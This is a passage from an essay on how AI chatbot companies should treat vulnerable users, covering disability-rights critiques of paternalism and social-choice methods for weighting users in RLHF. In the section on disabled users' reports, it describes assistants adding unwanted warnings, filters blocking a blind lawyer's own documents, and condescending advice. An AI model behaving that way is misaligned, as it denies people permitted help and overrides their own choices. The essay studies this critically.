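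A company could keep less revealing information, such as each user's weekly total of minutes, for longer. The total contains nothing that the user said, and leaking it would be much less embarrassing than leaking a note about her loneliness. But it would be a poor measure of dependence by itself, because it would also flag the lawyer, who uses the chatbot for work. The company therefore shouldn't restrict anyone on that basis. It could instead show all users their own totals over the past year and let them delete the record. The lawyer would ignore his, but a user who had stopped seeing her friends might recognise a dependence that the chatbot could not detect.

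## Disability-rights and anti-paternalist objections

Even a system that always recognised vulnerable people could wrong them by how it treated them. Relatives, doctors and governments have long wronged disabled people in this way, often taking decisions away from them in the name of protection. Disability activists and scholars object that calling people vulnerable blames their bodies for their problems, takes away their authority over their own lives, makes others less likely to believe them, and reserves help for people who seem blameless. A policy that answers one objection may still be open to the others.

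### Barriers and bodies

Disabled activists in Britain developed the social model of disability in the 1970s. As *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* explains, the model separates impairment, a person's underlying condition, from disability, which results from how society responds to that condition. If a library has only steps at the entrance, a wheelchair user can't get in. A ramp would remove the disability without changing her impairment.

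Supporters of the social model of disability object that the word "vulnerable" draws attention to people's impairments and away from the barriers they face. Brown (2012), in *Re-moralising ‘vulnerability’*, describes two British examples. One critic argues that calling people with learning difficulties vulnerable makes sexual abuse look like an inevitable result of their impairments, which takes attention away from the abusers. Other researchers argue that when the police treat disabled victims of hate crime as vulnerable, they concentrate on supporting the victim and may do less to prosecute the attacker.

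The best reply is that impairments matter as well as barriers. Ramps do not relieve chronic pain, and critics within disability studies think the social model neglects what living with an impairment is like. Kittay's daughter Sesha would need constant care even in the most accessible city. The UN's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* accommodates both points by treating disability as the result of an interaction between people's impairments and the barriers around them.

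This objection also works much better against lists of vulnerable groups than against the other accounts. Luna could call the library steps a layer of vulnerability, and Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds could call them a situational source. But people who say "vulnerable" without naming a threat still invite others to look for the cause in the person's body. An AI company could avoid this by replacing "blind users are vulnerable," which suggests treating blind users differently, with the more specific "some users can't check our reading against the page," which suggests giving them a way to check.

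### Authority over one's own life

People whom others consider vulnerable may lose the legal power to make their own decisions. For example, a court might appoint a guardian to choose where someone lives. Article 12 of the UN's 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people "legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity means having rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a lease. States must also provide the support people need to exercise this capacity.

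The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, interprets this article very strictly in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. People differ in that skill, but the Committee holds that nobody should lose legal capacity for lacking mental capacity.

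States have traditionally removed legal capacity because of a person's diagnosis, because a decision seemed bad, or because the person couldn't understand or weigh the relevant information. The last approach, the functional test, is often considered the least discriminatory because it assesses one decision at a time. England and Wales use a version of it, but *The relationship between capacity and credibility* explains that this version applies only when the inability results from a mental disability or cognitive impairment.

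Suppose two women are about to give their savings to a man they met online, and neither can weigh the evidence that he is a fraud, one because of a learning disability and the other because she is in love. Under this test, a court could take the decision away from the first woman but not the second. The Committee rejects functional tests partly because authorities apply them in this discriminatory way and partly because it doubts that anyone can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

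The Committee wants states to replace substituted decisions with supported ones. A substitute decides for someone, while a supporter helps her decide, perhaps by explaining a lease in plain language or interpreting her gestures for the landlord. If nobody can find out what an adult wants, the Committee says her supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

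The convention treats children differently from adults by keeping their best interests as a primary consideration and weighing their views according to their age and maturity. So the 15-year-old's parents should ask for his views on his companion chatbot before deciding, but they may sometimes overrule him, an authority nobody has over the surgeon.

The Committee also insists that protection must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Disability advocates call a similar idea the dignity of risk, a phrase the American writer Robert Perske popularised in 1972 when writing about people with intellectual disabilities. Adults take risks when they move house, fall in love or change jobs. A person whose carers remove every risk misses much of what makes a life her own, as well as the chance to learn. For example, a man who has never taken a bus alone won't have learned what to do if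 he misses his stop.

Warning people about danger is compatible with the dignity of risk. A user can hardly choose a risk she doesn't know about, so a chatbot that concealed one to avoid seeming bossy would leave her with less of a choice. The idea also doesn't justify a company exposing users to risks for its own convenience, since the users didn't choose them.

In English law, classing adults as "vulnerable" can give others considerable power over them. Government guidance in 2000 grouped older and disabled people as "vulnerable adults". Brown reports that the High Court also gained wider powers to intervene in the lives of adults who were vulnerable but not mentally incapacitated. Some legal scholars warned that these powers could be almost unlimited. For instance, a court might forbid a woman to move in with an abusive partner because it thought she could not work out the safest course.

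Directors of social services began to change the language in 2005, and practitioners now usually speak of an "adult at risk". This is an improvement, because it prompts people to ask what the adult is at risk of. But the change is smaller than it looks, because under the Care Act 2014 a council must make enquiries when an adult with care needs faces abuse or neglect and can't protect herself *because of* those needs. A supporter of the social model could fairly complain that the legal test still places part of the cause in her.

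### Whether the Committee goes too far

Many lawyers and doctors think the Committee has misread the convention. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* (Finnerty and Laing, 2022) surveys their arguments. One is that the convention never mentions abolishing substituted decisions or the best-interests standard. Another is that Article 12 protects a person's "rights, will and preferences", so a state that considered only her will and preferences might fail to protect her right to life or health.

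The European Court of Human Rights has taken a less strict view than the Committee. In a Finnish case, a man with an intellectual disability wanted to move to the far north to live with his former foster parents, but his court-appointed mentor refused to allow it. The judges held that Finland had properly balanced his self-determination against the need to protect him.

Critics also worry that the Committee's approach would harm the people it is meant to help. A supporter who interprets what someone wants has a lot of influence, and if the law treats the decision as that person's own, nobody may check what the supporter did. Supporters could then end up deciding for people without the safeguards that now apply to substituted decisions.

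This worry is hard to dismiss because some people with profound intellectual disabilities could not understand a proposed operation however much help they had. Kittay has long objected that the disability movement's ideal of directing one's own care leaves out people like Sesha. Michael Bach, who supports reform, accepts the difficulty in Craigie, Bach and colleagues' *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (2019), where he points out that it is unclear what "100% support" would mean.

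Bach's solution requires only that the person has an intention, which others may have to interpret. Supporters can supply the understanding needed to act on it. Suppose a woman who doesn't use language relaxes when she hears music and pulls away from strangers. Her supporters could choose a home with a piano and ask a nurse she knows to take her blood. Her will would guide these choices. But if she needed heart surgery, she might never have expressed anything relevant to that decision. Her supporters would then be deciding for her, however the law classified the decision.

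The Committee therefore seems right about what should normally happen but wrong to allow no exceptions. Arlene Kanter, another contributor to the same discussion, suggests that laws could make exceptions fairer by permitting intervention in emergencies on grounds that apply to everyone, disabled or not. A chatbot company could adopt a similar rule. Its chatbot would urge anyone who describes taking an overdose to call an ambulance, but would not treat users as incapable of ordinary choices because they mention schizophrenia.

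Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds require protection to restore autonomy. This is a good reply to the charge that all protection is paternalistic, but helpers can still give up on autonomy too soon. Researchers cited in *Support for decision-making guidance in England* argue that the English test of mental capacity makes it easier for others to take over complex decisions. A chatbot could do something similar if it respected a user's choice of film but steered her choice of job, which matters far more to her life.

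Planning in advance can sometimes protect people while leaving them in charge of the decision. The Committee supports letting disabled people write instructions for a future crisis and decide when those instructions take effect. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that such instructions should be able to override what the person wants during the crisis. The surgeon could do something similar on a much smaller scale by telling her chatbot one afternoon to stop chatting at midnight, whatever she says later.

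If she changes her mind at two in the morning, it is hard to say which of her wishes has more authority. The chatbot could remind her of the instruction and then wait ten minutes before letting her cancel it, a delay she would have chosen herself.

### Being believed

Calling someone vulnerable also affects how other people see them. The philosopher Erinn Gilson argues that people associate vulnerability with weakness and like to think of themselves as invulnerable, which gives them a reason to keep their distance from anyone labelled vulnerable. *Situating Vulnerability* takes from Gilson the point that calling a group vulnerable is a social act that can misrepresent its members.

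The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully adds that we notice some kinds of dependence and overlook others. The blind lawyer's sighted colleagues depend on electric light, on the people who repair it and on whoever chose a readable typeface, but nobody calls them vulnerable for that reason. His dependence on a screen reader stands out mainly because fewer people share it.

People may also be less likely to believe someone they see as fragile or confused. Scully has written about the familiar question "Does she take sugar?", which people ask a disabled woman's companion instead of the woman herself. Such a label can even make a person's protests count against her. If she says she is perfectly capable, a suspicious doctor may conclude that she doesn't understand her condition.

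AI models can discount disabled people's judgment in a similar way. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, of which 175 were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI models to rate the comments from 1 to 10. The averages for the ableist comments were:

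| Rater | How toxic | How ableist |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 |

All four models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, although for Llama the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gaps involved comments that sounded kind. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80.

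The models also overestimated the prejudice in some comments. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6. A moderation system that used Claude's score to protect disabled people might have deleted a disabled person's objection to a slur.

Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations of why comments were ableist, and many found them generic, clinical or condescending. When someone prayed for God to take away a person's wheelchair for ever, Gemini called the comment extremely malicious. A disabled reader thought the speaker might not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently. These were 2024 models, so the scores may not apply to current ones, but the method is still a good way to check whether a model's assessments of harm match those of the people it is meant to protect.

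One reply to the charge of stigma is to stop treating vulnerability as unusual. Rogers and colleagues quote the philosopher John O'Neill, who thinks that recognising our common vulnerability "robs the fact of dependency of its potentially humiliating condition". They hope that people will then help each other out of solidarity. This would help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. If a chatbot tells everyone that all humans are vulnerable but simplifies its answers only for blind users, they will still notice that it treats them differently.

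Refusing to label people vulnerable can also discredit them. When a woman says she can't manage alone and others tell her she is as capable as anyone, they haven't believed her. The objection therefore supports believing people about their own needs, including when they say they need more help than others expect.

### Seeming to deserve help

Brown examines how British governments have used vulnerability to decide who gets scarce help. In housing law, for example, vulnerability is one ground for giving a homeless person priority. In 1993 a court ruled that a woman's past drug and alcohol use did not make her vulnerable enough to qualify. Officials usually have a lot of discretion in such cases, and Brown thinks they tend to favour people who behave as they expect vulnerable people to behave.

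Research on housing offices suggests that women often benefit because they are more inclined to be deferential and accept dependence. Young black men with mental health problems, however, can miss out on services they need because professionals who see them mainly as a threat may not think of them as vulnerable at all.

Brown also criticises the promise to protect "the most vulnerable" while cutting welfare. The British government made such pledges thirteen times in its 2010 spending review. Because nobody had clearly defined the group, it was hard to show that the government had broken its word. Brown thinks this language helps turn welfare from a right into a gift for which recipients are expected to be grateful.

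But the label can get people help they would otherwise be refused. Staff working with a British grant for vulnerable children liked its focus because it helped to overcome prejudice against some of the groups. If officials already blame a family for its problems, calling the children vulnerable may persuade them to help. Brown accepts this benefit, which is substantial when people would otherwise get no help.

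Goodin prefers clear rules to officials' discretion, and such rules would be a better remedy than dropping the word "vulnerability". The agency would then owe a woman on benefits the same amount whether she cried or swore on the phone.

A chatbot could make the officials' mistake too. One man might write that he is frightened and doesn't know how he will get through the night, while another in the same danger insults the chatbot. A model that had learned to associate vulnerability with sadness and politeness might comfort the first man and end the conversation with the second. Developers could test for this by sending pairs of messages that contain the same facts in different tones.

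### What disabled users report

Studies of disabled people's experiences suggest that AI systems can be overprotective and inattentive at the same time. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One participant had told an assistant about having muscular dystrophy and later mentioned feeling unwell. The assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. When another participant, who cannot stand, asked about a medicine, an assistant warned against standing up too quickly.

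That participant suspected that the warning was meant to protect the company from liability. They also kept getting unwanted reminders not to endanger their disability benefits, and suggested a setting that would let users opt out of such precautions. Taheri and colleagues think the setting is worth testing if it applies only to a condition the user names and is easy to reverse. A person who knows spinal muscular atrophy well may still need a warning about a new drug.

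Some advice was prejudiced as well as unhelpful. A writer with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it advised learning to handle feedback better. A writing assistant changed "with" to "despite having" in a description of an author with multiple sclerosis. Disabled participants in a 2023 focus-group study by Gadiraju and colleagues had already found chatbot answers subtly offensive and reductive. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) summarises other research in which models portrayed disabled people as lacking independence, or disability as something to fix.

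The participants mostly wanted assistants to follow instructions. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the twelve first described a practical request, such as leaving out asterisks that a screen reader would read aloud. None of them suggested, unprompted, that assistants ask users about disability. Taheri and colleagues conclude that an assistant should act on the need a person states without requiring a diagnosis.

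This fits the social model well and makes the detection problem easier, because a system that reliably does what blind users ask doesn't have to infer that they are blind. But users then have to know what to ask for and keep asking, which is why seven participants welcomed memory features. These features can also go wrong. One participant's assistant learned that caregivers help in the mornings, and then ended its answers with a reminder to have them loosen the cap on a water bottle.

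Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, often because it didn't judge them. A blind participant had seen taxi drivers cancel after learning that their passenger was blind. Rules that kept disabled people away from warm, personal chatbots would therefore take this easier way to disclose from people who already have reason to be wary of strangers. The benefit isn't universal, though, since one participant avoided having a ChatGPT account for fear that it would judge them.

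Most participants were experienced with technology, and four reported no disability-related failures, so the study can't show how common these problems are. It also focused more on general assistants than on companion apps. Researchers know less about how users experience refusals triggered by safety filters, a topic *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) calls underexplored.

### Access and paternalism for the blind lawyer

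The lawyer's assistant still has to adapt to his blindness, even if that means treating him differently from his sighted colleagues, but it should do so without taking charge of him. Under the convention, disabled people are entitled to "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that let them exercise their rights equally without imposing a disproportionate burden on others. Refusing such an adjustment is itself a form of discrimination.

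An adjustment gives a blind lawyer access if it provides something his colleagues get by looking at the page. Examples include reading a contract word for word, announcing headings, describing a signature and mentioning that someone crossed out a clause by hand. If the scan is blurred, the assistant should also say which words it is unsure of, because a sighted lawyer would see the blur.

An adjustment for a disabled user who works in law is paternalistic if the assistant, having decided that this is better for him, withholds something his colleagues have or makes a choice that they make for themselves. Examples include summarising a contract when he asked for the full text, explaining basic legal terms, and softening a client's angry letter. The same summary would be fine if he had asked for it. Because the difference depends on who chose the adjustment, an engineer can't settle every case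 with a list of good and bad features.

Warnings are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant tells him to have a sighted colleague check every contract. If the assistant misreads one clause in 500, he needs to know that, and so does a sighted lawyer who listens to contracts while driving. The assistant should tell both once and let them decide what to do. Repeating the warning with every document would add no information, and giving it only to blind users would wrongly suggest that the problem is their blindness rather than the assistant's error rate.

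Some rules that treat everyone alike affect blind people more than others. Suppose a blind man uses an AI assistant to read documents aloud while he prepares a case about a factory accident, and a safety filter stops it from reading graphic descriptions of injuries. A sighted colleague who met the same refusal could read the page, but he would lose access to his own evidence, even though the designers never thought about blind users. The company should let him turn the filter off for documents he supplies.

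His access can also depend on his privacy. In a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. If the company kept his contracts to watch for signs that he was struggling, he might have to go back to asking a colleague to read them to him.

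## Turning vulnerability into extra weight or extra voice

A company can let a blind lawyer turn off a safety filter for his own documents, but some of its decisions affect every user, such as how affectionate its chatbot is by default and whether the chatbot ever suggests logging off. Users want different things, so the company needs some way to combine their interests or their votes. If it thinks vulnerable users should have more influence, it can count their gains and losses more heavily (extra weight) or count their judgments more heavily (extra voice), and these two methods can lead to opposite decisions.

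### How pooled ratings settle disagreements

Developers already combine many people's judgments when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a preference model, also called a reward model. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF treats raters as interchangeable, so a real conflict between two groups looks like random error.

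Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks each answer by how often people would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that few people object to when there are many possible answers, and the more popular answer when there are only two. A single comparison from each rater doesn't show how much anyone cares, so a minority with a lot to lose counts for no more than a minority with a mild dislike.

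Researchers disagree about how strongly RLHF favours the majority's preferred answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if just over half of raters prefer an answer, a chatbot trained only to maximise its reward will give that answer every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that RLHF can produce a chatbot that gives each answer about as often as a randomly chosen rater would pick it. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about how strongly the developer pushes the chatbot to maximise its reward. Developers usually also keep the chatbot fairly close to an earlier version of itself, so real systems probably fall between these two results.

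A small group's preferences can also get lost earlier, while the reward model is learning. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance.

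### A hundred users and two styles

Suppose a companion app has 100 users. Ninety are robust, so a very affectionate chatbot does them no harm, and ten are vulnerable to becoming dependent on it. The company can choose this unrestricted style or a bounded one, which is less affectionate and encourages people to see their friends. The table shows how much each user gains or loses compared with having no chatbot.

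| | 90 robust users | 10 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted style | +3 each | −10 each | 170 |
| Bounded style | +1 each | +2 each | 110 |

If everyone counts equally, the unrestricted style wins, although it seriously harms one user in ten. The simplest way to change this is a weighted sum, in which the company multiplies each person's gain or loss (U) by a weight (w) before adding them up:

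W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If each robust user has a weight of 1 and each vulnerable user a weight of w, the unrestricted style scores 270 − 100w and the bounded style scores 90 + 20w. The bounded style scores higher when a vulnerable user counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a robust user.

To use these weights, the company has to know who is vulnerable. Suppose five of the ten users it has labelled vulnerable are robust. The scores become 270 − 35w and 90 + 15w, so the weight has to exceed 3.6. Most of this increase occurs because only five vulnerable people are left to protect; even with perfect labels, the weight would have to exceed about 3.2. The rest comes from giving extra weight to the five mislabelled users, who are better off with the unrestricted style.

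### Priority without labels

A company can avoid labels by applying a concave function to each person's well-being, so that a gain counts for less the better off the person is. This expresses Parfit's priority for the worse off as a formula. A common choice is h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, where u is a person's well-being, or the logarithm of u when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, the company adds up well-being, and as ρ falls, the worse off get more priority.

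Suppose all 100 users start with a well-being of 20. With the logarithm, the unrestricted style still scores higher, by 305.2 to 304.9. If ρ is −1, the bounded style scores higher. It also scores higher with the logarithm, by 300.4 to 289.1, if the vulnerable users start at 12 instead of 20. So this approach takes account of how badly off people are or will become, whatever the cause. It gives less help to someone like the 15-year-old, who is content and might still be fairly well off after losing his companion.

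The strictest approach is maximin, which means choosing whatever is best for the person or group that does worst. Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to groups:

choose the behaviour with the largest value of min(U₁, U₂, …, Uₖ)

Their method groups raters by preference, finds the group the chatbot serves worst, trains the chatbot to do better for that group, and repeats. In one test, 80% of raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced cheerful but long reviews, while the new method produced cheerful, short ones.

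In the companion example, maximin favours the bounded style because the worst-off users gain 1 instead of losing 10. But it would still favour that style if there were a million robust users and only one vulnerable one, which seems too strict. The groups may also have nothing to do with vulnerability. For example, people who like short film reviews are a minority, but they don't need protection.

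Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, combine these approaches in one formula:

W = w₁h(U₁) + w₂h(U₂) + … + wₙh(Uₙ)

The weights give a chosen group a fixed priority, while the function h gives priority to whoever is doing badly at the moment. Ding and colleagues use U to measure how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences, so their formula distributes voice, but a company could use it for well-being too. They prove that if ρ is low enough, the fixed weights stop affecting the result and the formula gives the same answer as maximin. A company that wants to favour both children and the worst off will therefore lose the priority for children if it raises the priority for the worst off too far.

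### Bounds on harm

A company may find it easier to decide how much harm is unacceptable than to choose a weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a set floor. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which some people's weight rises from w to w + η. The extra weight η is zero for anyone who would be above the floor anyway, and just large enough to keep the others from falling below it.

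Suppose the companion company sets the floor at zero and lets its chatbot switch between styles. If the chatbot uses the unrestricted style in one conversation out of six, vulnerable users break even on average and the total rises from 110 to 120. Here η is 0.5, so each vulnerable user counts for 1.5, the same tipping point as before. That number follows from the decision that nobody should lose overall, so the company didn't have to choose it.

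Maximin is a special case in which the company sets the floor as high as it can for everyone at once. The chatbot would then use the unrestricted style in one in 14 conversations, and every user would gain about 1.14.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this approach on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some of them worse off. With a welfare floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare was lower. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

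Even with this guarantee, a person could still be better off without the chatbot, because Wojtowicz and colleagues define zero as the welfare someone would get from a model that chose between answers at random. The floor also applies only to a person's average across conversations. In the companion example, vulnerable users average zero, but one conversation in six harms them. If a single conversation could do lasting damage, the company would also need to limit the harm from each conversation. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when AI tools should ask users for clarification, moves toward this by measuring welfare from actual outcomes rather than expected ones.

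Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety rule restricts, who defined it and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Such reports would at least let users challenge a floor that a company had set for its own convenience.

### Guarantees for each group

If the company can tell its users apart, it could largely avoid the conflict by giving robust users the unrestricted style and vulnerable users the bounded one, for a total of 290. But people belong to several groups at once, and a widowed night nurse can't get one answer as a widow and another as a night worker.

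In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a training method that limits "distortion" for every group at once, even when groups overlap. A group's distortion is the welfare it would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by the welfare it actually gets, so a distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that treated everyone alike.

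The company has to name the groups in advance and identify their members, which is difficult for something like dependence. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because fewer of their members take part in training. It also covers only a group's average, so one member can be badly harmed even when the guarantee is met. The method learns what is good for a group from what its members choose, so it may not help people who choose things that harm them.

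### Where a weight could come from

None of these methods can determine how much vulnerable people should count. An account of vulnerability could help by specifying who should get extra weight, how much, and for which harms.

Lists of vulnerable groups identify who is vulnerable, but not how vulnerable they are or to which harms. A company that doubled the weight it gave to every 15-year-old's interests would therefore double the weight of their taste in jokes as well as their risk of becoming dependent. On the universal view, everyone is vulnerable, so giving everyone the same extra weight doesn't change the result. Universal vulnerability is a better basis for a minimum level of protection for everyone, which covers people even if the company doesn't know they need it.

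The term "pathogenic vulnerability" applies to people whom a company has harmed through its attempts to help. The company owes them a remedy, but that doesn't mean all their future interests should count for more. Dependence also creates special duties without giving anyone's interests more weight, as with the nurse and her patient.

Luna's procedure estimates how likely and how bad each harm is. This makes her layers seem the most promising basis for extra weight, but the table already includes those estimates. Vulnerable users lose 10 from the unrestricted style because they are vulnerable, so multiplying that loss by 1.5 would count their vulnerability twice. If the company thinks 10 is too low, it should correct the number. Once the loss exceeds 16 per person, the bounded style comes out ahead even when everyone counts equally.

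There are two better reasons for extra weight. First, many vulnerable people are badly off, and some moral views give priority to the worse off. This would support extra weight for a widow in debt, but not for a contented teenager. Second, a company may regularly underestimate what vulnerable people lose, perhaps because they rarely complain. Extra weight would then correct for poor measurement, and the company should drop it once it can measure the losses properly. Neither reason makes vulnerability itself a ground for extra weight. Vulnerability is more useful for deciding whose losses to measure carefully and where to set a floor.

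### When users vote for what harms them

Suppose the company holds a vote instead. If everyone votes for the style that is better for them, the unrestricted style wins by 90 to 10, and each vulnerable user would need more than nine votes to change the result. This is much more than the weight of 1.5, because a vote doesn't measure that the choice matters six times as much to a vulnerable user as to a robust one.

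Vulnerable users may also vote for the unrestricted style, since the users in *Who's in Charge?* gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. If four of the ten vulnerable users voted for the unrestricted style, each vulnerable user would need more than 45 votes to change the result. If five or more did, no number of extra votes would change it. So extra weight would favour the bounded style, but giving vulnerable users extra voice might only strengthen support for the unrestricted one.

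Anyone's choices can conflict with their interests, not only those of vulnerable people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users sometimes picked answers with more errors, even though truthfulness was the value they asked for most.

If the company ignored the votes of users who seem too dependent to judge, it would be practicing the paternalism that disability activists object to. Removing people can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They are right that some answers don't express a real preference. But someone who is ill or exhausted may answer inconsistently about things that matter a great deal to her, so a filter could remove the people the company most needs to hear from.

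Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the developer's judgments to new cases, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public.

The blind lawyer has evidence that sighted raters lack about whether an assistant reads contracts clearly. That justifies giving him extra voice on this question, but not on whether the assistant should tell rude jokes. Coyne thinks any authority raters have comes largely from being a random or representative group, which doesn't by itself give vulnerable people extra votes. But Coyne notes that some people think small minorities should have more influence than their numbers would give them.

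Coyne recommends that developers split what they ask raters into separate questions. A user's vote for the unrestricted style is good evidence that she enjoys it, but weaker evidence that it will be good for her in a year. The company can accept her answer about enjoyment and look for other evidence about whether the style will be good for her, such as how similar users were doing a year later, without treating her as incompetent.

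It could also ask her to judge with more information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences, so they don't have to predict them. The 15-year-old could rate his companion after reading a plausible account of how his friendships might look next summer. This leaves the judgment to him, but the simulation could be wrong, or the company could slant it towards the answer it wants. Asking him again in six months would be slower but harder to manipulate.

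A floor is paternalistic if it stops a vulnerable adult who understands the risk from choosing the unrestricted style for herself. It is not paternalistic to stop 90 robust users from imposing that style on ten people whom it harms, because this protects the ten from other people's choices. The company could largely avoid paternalism by making the bounded style the default and letting adults switch after a clear warning. Users who switched would take the risk only for themselves.

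### People who cannot vote

Some affected people have no vote only because nobody has asked them. The woman on benefits doesn't use the system that sets her payments, but she could judge whether its letters are clear and which mistakes would hurt her most. If the agency can recruit her, it doesn't need someone else to speak for her.

One way to recruit fairly is sortition, the lottery used to choose citizens' assemblies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared two versions. In one, they trained models only on the ratings of a panel of 145 people. In the other, they kept every rater but weighted each by the chance of being chosen for such a panel:

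L = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here L is the error that training is meant to reduce. Each rater's L is an average over all their comparisons, so rating 500 answers gives a person no more weight than rating five. Both versions produced models that fitted the principles of a representative American panel better than ordinary training on the full pool did, and the 145-person panel worked best.

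But a representative panel does not necessarily hear from vulnerable people. Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, but not for disability, so a panel could meet all seven without including a blind person. Even with a proportionate share of seats, vulnerable people would be outnumbered, as in the 90–10 vote.

Others, such as babies and some people with profound intellectual disabilities, need a proxy. In Coyne's terms, a good proxy mainly provides evidence. Kittay can report what calms her daughter Sesha, but that wouldn't entitle her to a second vote on everything else. A proxy's interests may also differ from those of the person they speak for. The 15-year-old's parents might prefer a chatbot that reports everything he says, so a company that counted their votes as his would give the parents extra voice.

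Developers increasingly use AI models as proxies for people, because a model can predict what thousands of people would prefer at little cost. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. To address this, Ding and colleagues spend a limited budget for human ratings where the ratings should help most, giving priority to a chosen group and to people who are poorly represented in the data. In their tests, replacing 20% of the AI ratings with the correct ones gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing all of them.

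Ding and colleagues estimate where the AI ratings are wrong by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. If all four share a misconception about disabled people, the comparison may not reveal it. This is a realistic worry, given how the models in Phutane and colleagues' study rated ableist comments. For hens and people not yet born, the problem is worse, because nobody can check the predictions against their real answers. It seems safer to protect them with limits on harm, based on evidence about pain or health, than with simulated votes.

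### Incentives to claim vulnerability

If vulnerable people get extra weight, some people will falsely claim to be vulnerable. Suppose the companion company gives double weight to anyone who ticks a box saying they are vulnerable. If only the ten vulnerable users tick it, the bounded style wins by 130 to 70. But robust users prefer the unrestricted style, and if 31 of the 90 also tick the box, that style wins again and the policy fails to protect the vulnerable users.

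*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if raters can't get a better result by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking a person at random and following their preferences is strategyproof. Nobody has a reason to lie, because their answer matters only if they are picked. The company can give some people a higher chance of being picked, as long as those chances don't depend on what people report. If the chances depended on a box that users tick, users would have a reason to lie.

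Picking people at random protects against lying but takes no account of how much each person stands to lose, so it can do very badly when most people have a mild preference for something that seriously harms a few. In the companion example, the chatbot would use the unrestricted style 90% of the time, and each vulnerable user would lose 8.8 on average. Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, which uses a group's share of the population to limit how much influence it can gain by misreporting. This would stop a small group from taking over, but a small group that told the truth about a serious harm would face the same limit.

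A company could ask for proof of vulnerability, but this would shut out people without documents and treat honest users as suspects, as the Dutch tax authority treated parents. The company would do better to offer help that robust people have no reason to claim. If ticking the box only makes a user's own chatbot less affectionate, robust users who enjoy the affection won't tick it, and anyone who does probably wants the change. The company can therefore offer extra protection without proof much more easily than extra weight or extra voice. It would still miss people who need protection but don't ask for it, such as a 13-year-old registered as an adult.
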